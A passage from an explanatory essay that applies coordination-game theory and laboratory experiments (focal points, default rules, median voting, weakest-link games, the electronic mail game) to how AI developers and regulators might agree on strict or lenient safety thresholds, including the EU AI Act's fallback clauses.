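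### Spinners, leaders and votes

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people follow a law because of its penalties, its legitimacy or the expectations it creates. McAdams and Nadler (2003) separated these reasons in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, using a game in which two players each choose to insist or give way. If only one insists, that player gets $2 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, each gets $1. If both insist, each loses $1.

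Without guidance, each player insists half the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and they earn $0.50 on average. If both followed a random public signal for who should insist and who should give way, they would average $1. But once the signal has appeared, the player who is supposed to give way can expect to earn nothing by following it.

That makes the game a harder test than the one between A and B. If A and B knew each other's types and had no default, B would average 0.24 in the corresponding equilibrium. Under an S default, B gets 0.4, so even the developer that loses the disagreement does better than it would in a deadlock.

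Groups of 10 to 14 people played about nine rounds each, always with a new partner. There were four conditions, with two groups in each:

| Condition | What players saw before each round |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Spinner | A spinner that landed on one of the two outcomes in which exactly one player gives way |
| Random leader | The same kind of message, written on a blackboard by a participant chosen by lot |
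| Merit-based leader | The same kind of message, from a participant who had earned the role |

The researchers secretly gave the leaders their messages, in the same order as the spinner's results, and paid the leaders according to how many pairs followed the messages. Participants in the spinner condition were told they were entirely free to ignore the spinner.

Publicly highlighting an outcome made it more likely, even when a spinner had obviously picked it at random. A leader had a significantly stronger effect than the spinner only if the leader had earned the position, so some legitimacy added to the effect. The comparison between the spinner and the leaders is based on little data, though, because each condition had only two groups and people in the same group learn from each other's behaviour.

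The spinner is also more like a coin toss than a standing S default. It favoured different players in different rounds, so someone who gave way in one round could hope to win the next. An S default favours the same developers every time, and the experiment did not test whether people would keep accepting such a rule.

McAdams and Nadler also review earlier experiments in which a rule changed behaviour by more than its penalty could explain. Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter used a game with a good equilibrium, which everyone preferred, and a bad one. They added a 10 per cent chance of a 200-cent "punishment" for the choice that led to the bad equilibrium, and raised the pay for that choice by 20 cents to cancel the average penalty exactly. Significantly more people made the choice that led to the good equilibrium. The word "punishment" may have pointed people towards that choice, but participants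 may also have disliked the risk or tried to please the experimenters.

Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld put people in groups of three and had each decide whether to contribute to a common pot. Those who didn't contribute faced a small deduction, but keeping their money was still more profitable. When the group had voted for the deduction, contributions were three times as high as without it. The same deduction had no such effect when the experimenters imposed it. McAdams and Nadler suggest that voting for the rule showed the others that the voter intended to contribute. If so, developers might be more confident that others will follow a standard they helped write than an identical one from a regulator, because helping to write it is evidence of what they plan to do.

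The only earlier test they found with real conflict between the players was by Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher. Participants in a battle of the sexes game received private advice from the previous player in their role, and the advice strongly influenced them even though their partner could not see it.

People can have reasons to follow a rule besides what they expect others to do. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) gave people a sum to divide with a passive recipient, so there was nobody to coordinate with. Participants given a norm followed it without looking up information that they thought important when there was no norm. Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to law also depends on the groups they identify with. A developer might therefore follow a default out of a sense of duty, or reject one that it associates with a rival camp, whatever it expects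 its partner to do.

### When a focal point loses its pull

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that a small conflict of interest can greatly reduce coordination. They asked people to imagine choosing between Chicago's Sears Tower and another building, with a reward if an unseen partner chose the same one.

When the two buildings paid both players equally, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. Two people drawn at random from this group would match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). When the payoffs were very slightly unequal, so that one player did a little better at one building and the other player at the other, only 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. Random pairs from this group would match 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50 per cent expected if everyone tossed a coin.

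The players now had two things to consider, the fame of the building and the difference in pay, and could not tell which one their partner would act on. They were still willing to give up such a small amount. Crawford and colleagues found that the pattern of mismatches changed with the size of the difference in ways that equilibrium theory does not explain well. The pattern fitted better with people reasoning only a step or two ahead about what others will do.

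Higher stakes do not seem to solve this. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger sums of money made people more likely to choose the obvious option when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. In the unequal case, people matched about as often as they would have by choosing at random with the probabilities the mixed equilibrium predicts.

These results seem to conflict with McAdams and Nadler's, whose players followed a spinner even though one of them got $2 and the other got nothing. The most likely explanation is that a famous building is only a hint, and each player has to guess that the other noticed it and took it as a guide. Just before each choice, a spinner in front of the whole room shows both who should insist and who should give way. But the experiments also differ in other ways, including whether the money was real or imagined, so this explanation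 remains a conjecture.

If it is right, A and B should not count on a standard becoming the default just because it is well known. The largest developer's published threshold might look like the natural choice, but a rival that prefers another threshold can doubt whether anyone treats the first as binding. An explicit statement that "if developers announce different thresholds, the strict one applies" leaves much less room for that doubt.

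### Developers that will never adopt one of the standards

We have assumed so far that every developer would rather share the standard it dislikes than end up alone, but some may not. A company might consider the lenient threshold too dangerous ever to use, or find the strict one so expensive that it would rather use a different standard from everyone else. McAdams and Nadler make the same reservation about law. They argue that if one side values what is in dispute highly enough, there is no coordination problem for a focal point to solve.

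Heller and Kuzmics extend their model to include a few of these developers, whose types lie below 0 (they always adopt L) or above 1 (they always adopt S). We can call them *committed* and everyone else *flexible*. Committed developers must make up less than half of those on their own side. Announcements still convey only a direction, so a flexible developer cannot tell whether a partner that has announced L is committed to it.

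In this setting the odds of S and L after a disagreement are no longer free. Among equilibria in which flexible developers never mismatch with each other, adopt any standard that both prefer and reveal only their direction, just one is communication-proof. In that equilibrium the chance of L after a disagreement is

(share committed to L) ÷ (share committed to L + share committed to S).

The reason lies with developers that hardly care which standard they get. A developer of type 1/2 wants only to avoid a mismatch, so it will announce whichever standard makes one less likely:

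- If it announces S, it mismatches when its partner is committed to L and the default selects S.
- If it announces L, it mismatches when its partner is committed to S and the default selects L.

If the first risk is larger, developers slightly above one half will announce L to avoid it, so they no longer report their direction honestly. If the second is larger, those slightly below one half will announce S. Everyone is honest only if the two risks are equal. If q is the chance of L after a disagreement, the risks are equal when (1 − q) × (share committed to L) = q × (share committed to S), which gives the formula.

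Suppose half of all developers prefer each standard, 8 per cent are committed to L, and 2 per cent are committed to S. The formula requires disagreements to end in L 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose a regulator announces S as the default, and everyone else still announces their true direction. A developer of type u then gets 0.92u on average from announcing S, because it mismatches with the 8 per cent committed to L. It gets 0.5 from announcing L and never mismatches.

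| Type | Announces S | Announces L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.736 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.469 | 0.500 |

Types between 0.50 and about 0.54 now do better by announcing the standard they like less. When two of them meet, they adopt L even though both prefer S. An outsider therefore cannot choose any default they like and still get the full benefit of honest announcements.

The formula makes this problem look worse than it is, because it depends only on the ratio of the two committed groups. Shares of 0.08 and 0.02 per cent would fix the odds at 80 to 20, just as 8 and 2 per cent do. But with the smaller shares, only types between 0.5000 and 0.5004 would gain by misstating their preference, and they barely mind which standard they get. A regulator can therefore ignore the formula with little harm when committed developers are rare, but when they are common, many flexible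 developers will start to hedge, and the regulator's default will also lead to more mismatches.

Flexible developers that prefer L also get it more often when more of the developers on their side refuse S outright. If nobody is committed to S, the formula requires L after every disagreement.

### What a penalty changes

A regulator can create committed developers by punishing one of the choices. Suppose any developer that adopts L pays a penalty of k. B, whose type is 0.4, still gets 0.4 from sharing S but now gets only 0.6 − k from sharing L. This has different effects at different levels:

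| Penalty | What B does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Still prefers L, but follows an S default |
| From 0.2 to 0.6 | Prefers S, but would adopt L if sure that A would |
| Above 0.6 | Adopts S whatever A does |

In the first row, the effect comes mostly from coordination, and the penalty adds little. In the last row, A no longer matters, and the rule would bind B even if no other developer existed.

The two developers of types 0.3 and 0.2 both prefer L. No default affects them, because they don't disagree. The first would rather share S only if the penalty exceeds 0.4, and the second only if it exceeds 0.6.

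Enforcement against some developers can also change what the others do. Suppose a penalty applies only to companies that sell in one large market and is high enough to commit them to S. If no developer anywhere is committed to L, the chance of L after a disagreement is zero under the formula. S then becomes the default even between two companies that the regulator cannot reach, provided that they cannot tell which companies are bound by the law. If they can tell, they can use another default with each other.

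### The fallback clauses of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains fixed rules, something close to a default, and a threat to write rules if companies fail to produce their own. One fixed rule, in Article 51, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its own model is an exception, but two developers cannot avoid the threshold by agreeing on a higher one.

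Article 41 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a default rule. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which experts from industry and elsewhere negotiate in the European standards bodies. If those bodies refuse the task, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate, and no suitable standard is expected soon, the European Commission may adopt "common specifications" instead. It must repeal them once a harmonised standard replaces them. A company may depart from the specifications if it can show that its own solution is at least as good.

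This follows the same order as A and B's procedure, with agreement first and an outside rule only if agreement fails. But the Act allows the Commission to step in without requiring it to, and does not specify what the specifications would contain. Companies still waiting for a standard therefore don't know whether there will be a fallback rule or what it would require. In the game, A and B cannot match by relying on a default that is still unknown on the day they need it.

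The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The EU responded mainly by postponing the duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date, originally August 2026, covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date, originally August 2027, covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

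For now, the fallback for a missing standard is a delay, during which each company follows its own judgement. In A and B's game, this outcome has the most mismatches. But the game may overstate the harm of delay, because it assumes that both S and L are ready to use. Specifications written in a hurry might have been unusable.

Article 56(9) called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 for general-purpose models, the kind that A and B build. If the code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the EU's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules. The clause again left the content of those rules open, so it gave the drafters a reason to finish but no standard to fall back on.

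They finished on 10 July, late but before the August date. The Commission confirmed on 1 August that the code was adequate and has not needed the fallback. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty.

The code's safety chapter requires each signatory to define its own tiers of risk, decide which risks are acceptable and justify the decision. Two companies can therefore both comply while one applies S and the other L. The code does not settle the question that A and B face, so even with a default rule in the background, signing it does not amount to coordinating on a shared standard. Signatories do share a procedure, which makes their thresholds easier to compare and so reduces the loss from a mismatch.

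The signatures also do not show that people follow unenforced rules. The legal duties apply to Meta as well as to the signatories, and a company that stays outside the code has to show by other means that it complies, so signing is partly a way to save effort. The Commission could not fine companies for breaching these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after most of the signatures, but every company knew that the power was coming. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

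For two companies like those at 0.3 and 0.2, which both prefer the lenient threshold, L, those fines matter far more than the code or either fallback clause. Each company could write L into its framework and cite the other's as evidence of normal practice. To make them abandon L, the Commission would have to find that it does not meet the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and be willing to fine both companies.

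## Graded thresholds and more than two parties

So far A and B have had only two standards to choose from, but real thresholds can take many values. Suppose a test scores how much a model could help an attacker, from 0 to 10, and each developer must apply extra security to any of its models that reach the threshold it has set. A lower threshold is stricter because the extra security applies at a lower score. A wants both developers to use 4, and B wants both to use 7. They can now compromise on a value in between, but they also have many more ways to misstate what they want.

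### The median rule

The obvious compromise is the average, 5.5. But if A expects B to announce 7, A can announce 1 and lower the average to 4. Likewise, if B expects A to announce 4, B can announce 10 and raise the average to 7. If both exaggerate as far as the scale allows, the average is 5, as it would be for many other pairs of ideals.

Taking the median of the two ideals and the default removes this temptation. The median is the middle one of the three numbers:

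| Default | The three numbers in order | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 4, 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 4, 7, 9 | 7 |

If the default lies between the two ideals, it applies. Otherwise A and B adopt whichever ideal is closer to it. The result is always the middle of the three numbers, so it never lies outside the range between the two ideals. Setting the default at 0 gives the rule "the stricter of the two thresholds applies".

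The rule works if developers have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each has one ideal level and, on either side of it, prefers closer levels to more distant ones. If A's ideal is 4, A must prefer 5 to 6 and 3 to 2, but may rank 3 and 5 either way.

Suppose the default is 5, A prefers 4, and B announces 7. If A announces 6, the result is 6. Any announcement below 5 gives 5, and any announcement above 7 gives 7. A can therefore get any level from 5 to 7. It likes 5 best of these, and gets it by honestly announcing 4.

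B's announcement and the default are always the two ends of such a range. If A's ideal level is inside the range, A gets it by announcing it honestly. If it is outside, an honest announcement gets A the nearest end, which is the best level available. A therefore doesn't need to guess what B will say.

This argument fails if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose A's ideal is 4, but it prefers 8 to 5 because it has built its tests for levels 4 and 8 and would find anything in between expensive to measure. If B's ideal is 8 and the default is 5, the standard will be 5 if A honestly announces 4, but 8 if A announces 8.

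Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voting rules in which people with single-peaked preferences report only their ideal levels. He characterized the rules that are strategy-proof (nobody ever gains by misreporting), anonymous (it doesn't matter who casts which ballot) and efficient (no other level would be better for someone and worse for nobody). Every such rule takes the median of the voters' ideals and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. With two voters, there is only one fixed ballot, which is the default, so choosing such a rule for A and B means choosing one number.

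Asking developers how strongly they feel would not help. In *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013) let people also report how strong their preferences are, in a model where each option's value is linear in a person's type. They found that no efficient rule can use that information and still make honesty everyone's best choice.

### From voting to matching

If the only levels are S and L, the median rule is the same as the announce-then-default procedure. A standard named by both developers has two of the three ballots, and if they name different standards, the fixed ballot for the default decides. Gershkov and colleagues describe the voting version, in which all the fixed ballots are for the status quo, so a reform passes only if everyone favours it. The application to A and B's game is inferred from comparing the two models.

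That step needs one condition because A and B have to adopt the result themselves, whereas Moulin's voters send their ideals to a central authority. A and B will adopt it if every threshold they might agree on is better for both than a mismatch. A developer that lied and then followed the result would do no better than if it had been honest, and one that ignored the result would get only the mismatch payoff.

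If a developer with single-peaked preferences prefers the default to a mismatch, it also prefers the result to a mismatch. This is because the result always lies between the developer's ideal and the default, so the developer likes it at least as much as the default.

A compromise can still fail if A and B keep talking. Suppose a developer values a shared threshold at 1 if it is the developer's ideal, 0.4 if it is one level away, 0.3 if it is two levels away and 0.2 if it is three levels away. With a default of 5, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.3. If they instead tossed a coin between A's ideal of 4 and B's ideal of 7, each would get 0.6 on average, so both would abandon the compromise.

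If each step away from its ideal is equally bad for A, A refuses the coin toss, because 5 is one step from its ideal and the toss leaves it 1.5 steps away on average. The median rule is therefore safest where small departures from a developer's ideal do little harm.

### Options that do not form a scale

Some choices have no natural order. For example, three institutes might each offer a test suite, and developers might rank the three in any order. Heller and Kuzmics extend their model to this case and find that a coin toss still works as the default, but a fixed default may not.

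Suppose suite X is the default whenever two developers name different suites. Developer A values sharing Y at 0.90, Z at 0.85 and X at 0.10. One developer in ten likes Y best, six in ten like Z best and the rest like X best.

| Rule when announcements differ | A announces Y (honest) | A announces Z |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt X | 0.180 | 0.550 |
| Toss a coin between the two named suites | 0.765 | 0.740 |

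Under the X default, A's best chance of avoiding X is to name the popular suite. With the coin, the pair adopts A's announcement or its partner's with equal odds. A's announcement matters only when the coin picks it, so A wants to name its true favourite.

The graded scale avoids this problem because a disagreement doesn't automatically lead to the default. If A's ideal is 4, the other developer's is 7, and the default is 3, the median rule gives 4. A rule that fell back to 3 whenever the announcements differed would leave both developers worse off, and A might announce 7 to avoid the default.

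The theory is also less complete with more than two options. Heller and Kuzmics prove that in any equilibrium that survives further talk, developers adopt an option if both like it best, and choose the same option whenever they send the same message. Heller and Kuzmics could neither prove nor disprove that developers also choose the same option after sending different messages.

### Three or more developers

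Now suppose n developers choose between S and L, and all get 0 unless they all adopt the same standard. Heller and Kuzmics show that their two-player theorem also holds in this case, with the default applying unless all n developers announce the same standard.

However, unanimity becomes rare as the group grows. With evenly spread types, two developers agree half the time, three agree a quarter of the time and six agree only once in 32. A default that applies after any disagreement therefore becomes almost the same thing as a fixed rule. Majority voting keeps more of the benefit of talking, as these average payoffs calculated from the model show:

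| Developers | Each follows its own preference | S unless all announce L | Majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.516 | 0.594 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.562 |

Heller and Kuzmics point out that with three players, a plain default is no longer always best on average, because a majority vote does better than either default for some distributions of types.

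In Moulin's terms, a group of three developers has two fixed ballots. If both are on S, the group adopts L only when all three developers announce it. If one is on S and the other on L, they cancel out and the majority of developers decides. Gershkov and colleagues work out how a planner should place the fixed ballots to maximize the average payoff. When types are independent and evenly spread, each option's share of the fixed ballots should match the share of people who like it best. In A and B's game, that means half on each standard.

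The same choice arises on the graded scale. Suppose three developers have ideals of 4, 6 and 9, and the default is 5. Putting both fixed ballots on the default gives 4, 5, 5, 6, 9, so they adopt the median, 5. In general, with n − 1 fixed ballots on the default, the group adopts the default unless every ideal lies on the same side of it, in which case the group adopts the ideal nearest to it. If the fixed ballots were at 0 and 10 instead, the three developers would adopt the median of their own ideals, 6, which is closer to those ideals on average.

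But the plain median gives 6, which the developer whose ideal is 4 likes less than the default of 5. With n − 1 copies of the default, nobody ends up with a level it likes less than the default. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023), in *Binary public decisions with a status quo*, reach a related result for two options when people can pay each other. They require that nobody gain by misreporting or lose by taking part, and that no other such rule do better. Unanimity is the only rule that meets these requirements and treats everyone alike.

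Setting the fixed ballots to the same value also prevents developers from using their ballots to do each other favours. Suppose A's ideal is 4, B's is 9 and a third developer, C, doesn't care. Under the plain median, C can set the outcome anywhere between 4 and 9, so it could announce 4 to please A without making itself worse off. With two fixed ballots at 5, the result is 5 whatever C announces.

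De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, study rules for groups of three or more in which some members may be indifferent. They prove that if every level is attainable and no person or pair can gain by misreporting, the rule must have a single default level, apart from a separate provision for the case where nobody has a preference. Under these rules, larger groups can't gain by misreporting together either. With only two people, De and colleagues note that a rule can also meet these conditions by always following the same person's ideal.

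### When some can match without the others

Heller and Kuzmics leave for future research the case where members of a subgroup gain by matching each other even if the other parties don't join them. This case matters for AI developers because two large companies with a common threshold could compare their results and share auditors even if a third did not adopt it.

With S as the default, three developers of types 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 all adopt S because they disagree. The two that prefer L get 0.3 and 0.2. If those two instead adopted L together without the third, and each got a share s of what L is worth to it when everyone adopts it, they would get 0.7s and 0.8s. Both would gain by leaving if s were above 3/7, or about 0.43, and the third developer would get nothing.

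Neither of them would abandon S on its own, so all adopting S is still an equilibrium. But the two would now abandon it together if they could talk privately. De and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, since it covers groups that lie about their ideals, not groups that abandon the outcome. A default for many parties therefore has to satisfy the blocs that could manage without the rest, or include a penalty for leaving.

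### Weakest-link games

Large groups can fail to coordinate even when everyone wants the same outcome. In a *weakest-link game*, each player chooses a level of effort, and the group's result depends on the lowest level chosen. A shared defence against theft of dangerous models might work like this if an attacker needs only one poorly protected copy.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment. Players chose a whole number from 1 to 7, where a higher number meant more effort. Each earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus $0.10 times their own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

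All seven levels are equilibria, and everyone prefers the one at 7. But in experiments described in *When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds, and their choices quickly fell towards 1. In some sessions the experimenters then removed the charge for a player's own number, and people soon moved up to 7. When the charge returned, choices fell again.

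Group size matters because a player with more partners must be more confident in each of them. Suppose a player thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that *all* of them choose 7 is at least one half. The player therefore needs to be 50 per cent sure of a single partner, but about 87 per cent sure of each of five independent partners and about 95.5 per cent sure of each of 15. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, likewise traces the pattern to players' uncertainty about what others would do.

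In van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, pairs who stayed together reached the best equilibrium but pairs who changed partners every round did not, so a small group was not enough by itself. A lasting partner gives a player a reason to choose a high number early and accept a loss while the other catches up. A later experiment compared groups of five and seven and varied how many low choices a group could absorb before its payoff fell. According to Devetag and Ortmann, this tolerance affected people's opening choices more than group size did.

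The survey lists several remedies:

- Short costless messages of the form "I intend to play action…" helped groups settle on the best equilibrium quickly.
- Charging people to take part, or auctioning the right to play, had the same effect, presumably because nobody would pay to enter a game they expected to go badly.
- Groups that started small and grew slowly could keep a good precedent, provided that newcomers learned the group's history.

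Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That reading is generous, because they show that many remedies exist but don't show that real groups usually have them. They also admit that few of these experiments were designed to resemble any particular situation outside the laboratory. The players had no conflict of interest, unlike developers with different ideals.

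Freedom to leave can be useful in a weakest-link game, although it threatened the S default among three developers. Riedl let participants choose whom to interact with. In early rounds, those who chose high effort excluded those who chose low effort, and the excluded players then raised theirs. Groups of every size reached the best equilibrium and earned 40 to 60 per cent more than groups without this choice. Exclusion works here because everyone agrees on which level is best. Excluded developers who preferred another standard might form a second group instead.

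Bargaining can also discipline the least careful members. In most weakest-link experiments, members share what the group produces according to a fixed formula. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, let members negotiate their shares instead and found that coordination improved. Bargaining could have made coordination worse, because people who don't know what share they will get have less reason to make an effort.

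### The default as a bargaining position

The default has a quite different effect when one party can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This is often possible in a binding negotiation but not under the median rule.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal model an official who proposes a level of public spending to voters, who can only accept it or return to a level fixed in advance. Voters accept any proposal they like at least as much as that fallback, so the official proposes whichever acceptable level is best for the official.

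Suppose a developer whose ideal threshold is 8 makes a proposal to a responder whose ideal is 4. The responder dislikes a threshold in proportion to its distance from 4. If the default is 1, rejecting the proposal leaves the responder three levels from its ideal, so it accepts anything from 1 to 7, and the proposer gets 7. If the default is 3, rejection leaves the responder one level from its ideal, so it accepts nothing above 5.

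| Default | What the responder accepts | Result of the proposal | Result of the median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | only 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 |

Since a lower number is stricter, the strictest default leads to the most lenient agreement when the lenient developer makes the proposal. A regulator might set a default of 1 to frighten developers into caution, but it would also frighten the cautious developer, and the lenient one could exploit that. The same default is harmless if the cautious developer makes the proposal. The cautious developer would propose 4, and the lenient one would accept because 4 is closer than 1 to its preferred 8. A regulator therefore needs to know who will make the proposal before choosing a harsh default. The parties also need to know what the default contains, which the EU AI Act's clauses leave open.

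The proposer's advantage depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the proposer knows the responder's ideal. With a default of 1, a responder that could convince the proposer that its ideal was 2.5 would seem unwilling to accept anything above 4, and would get exactly what it wanted. Exaggeration would therefore help the responder, as it did with the average.

The proposer's power also depends on being unable to make a second offer. If the responder rejected 7, both would prefer any threshold from 4 to 6 to the default of 1, so they would have good reason to keep negotiating. A responder that expected this would reject 7. Rules that limit each side to one vote on one text give the proposer its power, but companies that can meet again next week have no such rules.

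### Committees, markets and delay

Standards bodies usually work by consensus, so nobody can force a vote on a single text. Each side can hold out until the other gives way.

Farrell and Saloner found that committees do better than markets, where one firm moves and others follow, because a failure to agree does less harm in a committee. Two firms that both insist in a committee lose some time and can try again, while two firms that both move at once in the market are stuck with different standards. Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixture, in which firms negotiate but either may break off and adopt its own standard. They found that this worked better than a committee without that option, because a firm that moves alone can end a deadlock.

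The delay in a committee can still cause large losses. Suppose A and B each get 0.6 from their own standard and 0.4 from the other's, and each month without agreement lowers both payoffs by 0.02. Holding out for another month is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 10 per cent chance of giving way in that month, since 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each gives way at a rate of 10 per cent a month. The wait then averages five months, which reduces each developer's average payoff by 0.10, from 0.5 to 0.4. This is no more than each would have got by giving way on the first day.

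A sharper conflict lasts longer. If the two standards were worth 0.8 and 0.2, the wait would average 15 months and the payoff would fall to 0.2.

Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe argued in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012) that such delay tends to let the better proposal win if each firm privately knows how good its own proposal is and firms with better proposals hold out longer. They found that waiting is better than an immediate random choice only when the gain in quality outweighs the lost time. A neutral party who can break a deadlock can improve on both, even without knowing anything about the proposals' quality. Reducing the firms' vested interest in their own proposals shortens the delay and can give them more reason to improve those proposals beforehand.

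This benefit is doubtful for safety thresholds. A developer may hold out because it has better evidence about the risk, but it may equally hold out because the other threshold would cost it more in sales. Holding out improves the standard only in the first case, and how long a developer holds out doesn't show which reason it has.

A default with a deadline can eliminate the delay. Suppose A and B know that S will apply in three months if they haven't agreed. A has no reason to give way before then, and B gains nothing by waiting for an outcome it can have today, so they settle on S at once. A coin toss scheduled for the same date would make both developers wait the full three months, because each expects 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 from waiting for the toss and only 0.4 from giving way now. If they use a coin toss, they should therefore hold it on the first day.

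## Where common knowledge fails

A default settles a disagreement only if both developers know about it and each is confident enough that the other does too. The announce-then-default procedure leaves A and B free to disagree about how common each preference is, but it relies on four other things being common knowledge between them:

- Each has received the other's announcement.
- Both mean the same thing by "strict" and "lenient".
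- Both have the same default in mind.
- Each would rather match than not.

Any of these can fail even when both developers are honest and want to agree.

### How sure a developer must be

Suppose A and B have announced different standards and the default is S. As before, a developer of type u follows the default only if it is at least 1 − u sure that its partner will too. A developer of type 0.2 must therefore be at least 80 per cent sure that its partner will follow the default, because it gives up a possible payoff of 0.8 for a possible 0.2.

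The partner's choice depends in turn on how sure the partner is. B could be certain that A knows the default and still hesitate, because A may doubt that B knows it. A might then expect B to adopt L, and so adopt L itself. Such doubts can undo an agreement even when both sides know all the relevant facts.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the best-known example of common knowledge failing. The version here involves a switch to a stricter standard, and its payoffs for A and B differ from the usual ones.

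Both developers currently use L. With probability 0.4, L has a flaw that makes S better for both, and A finds out. With probability 0.6 there is no flaw, and each developer does better with L whatever the other does. If A finds a flaw, its computer sends B a notice. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends at the first loss. Each developer then sees how many messages have reached it and chooses a standard.

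If the flaw is real, a developer gains 1 when both adopt S, loses 2 when it adopts S alone, and gets 0 when it keeps L. Adopting S is worthwhile if q − 2(1 − q) is at least 0, where q is the probability that its partner adopts S, so a developer must be at least two thirds sure that its partner will do so. A developer of type 1/3 needs the same confidence in the base game.

| What a developer has seen | Possible explanations | Highest possible chance that its partner adopts S |
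|---|---|---|
| B has received nothing | No flaw (0.6), or A's notice got lost (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04) | 0.04/0.64 = 6% |
| A has sent a notice and received no reply | The notice got lost (0.1), or B's reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) | 0.09/0.19 = 47% |
| B has received the notice and replied, but heard no more | B's reply got lost, or A's second message did | 47% |
| A has received one reply and answered it, but heard no more | A's second message got lost, or B's second reply did | 47% |

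Each row depends on the one above:

1. If B has received nothing, there is probably no flaw, in which case A keeps L. B therefore keeps L too.
2. If A has received no reply, the likelier explanation is that B never got the notice. By the first step, B then keeps L. A is at most 47 per cent sure that B will adopt S, which is less than the 67 per cent it needs, so A keeps L.
3. If B has replied and heard no more, the likelier explanation is that A never got the reply. By the second step, A then keeps L, and so does B.

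The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a thousand. The last message a developer sent is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it, because the reply could be lost only if the message arrived.

A more reliable channel doesn't help. If only one message in a thousand gets lost, the first 20 messages all arrive 98 per cent of the time. Both developers then know about the flaw, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels. But the highest possible chance in the later rows rises only from 47 to just under 50 per cent, and neither developer switches. Rubinstein concluded that even a very large finite number of levels of knowledge is quite different from common knowledge.

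### Two generals and a messenger

The mail game is closely related to an older puzzle from computer science, which Halpern and Moses (1990) analysed in detail in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two divisions of an army are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless certain that the other will too.

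The generals never attack, which can be proved by contradiction. If some plan worked, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages with which both generals attack. That number can't be zero, because without a message the second general wouldn't know about the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the receiver must attack even if it doesn't arrive. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

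Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. B learns from the first message that A wants to attack. A learns from the reply that B knows this, and B learns from the next message that A knows that B knows. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of delivered messages produces it.

The generals insist on certainty, but coordination can fail without that requirement. Rubinstein's players fail to coordinate even though they would accept a one in three risk of acting alone.

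Halpern and Moses also show that, strictly speaking, practical communication systems cannot produce common knowledge, because it requires everyone to learn something at the same moment. They propose weaker versions for when people need to act only within a fixed time of each other, or eventually. These are enough for many purposes. If A adopts S on Monday and B on Thursday, neither loses much. But allowing more time doesn't solve the generals' problem if messages can be lost, because the argument about the last message still applies.

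### When fewer confirmations work better

In Rubinstein's game, computers automatically confirm every message. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) makes messages voluntary and costly instead. The game then has several equilibria, including one in which A sends a single notice and the developers switch whenever it arrives.

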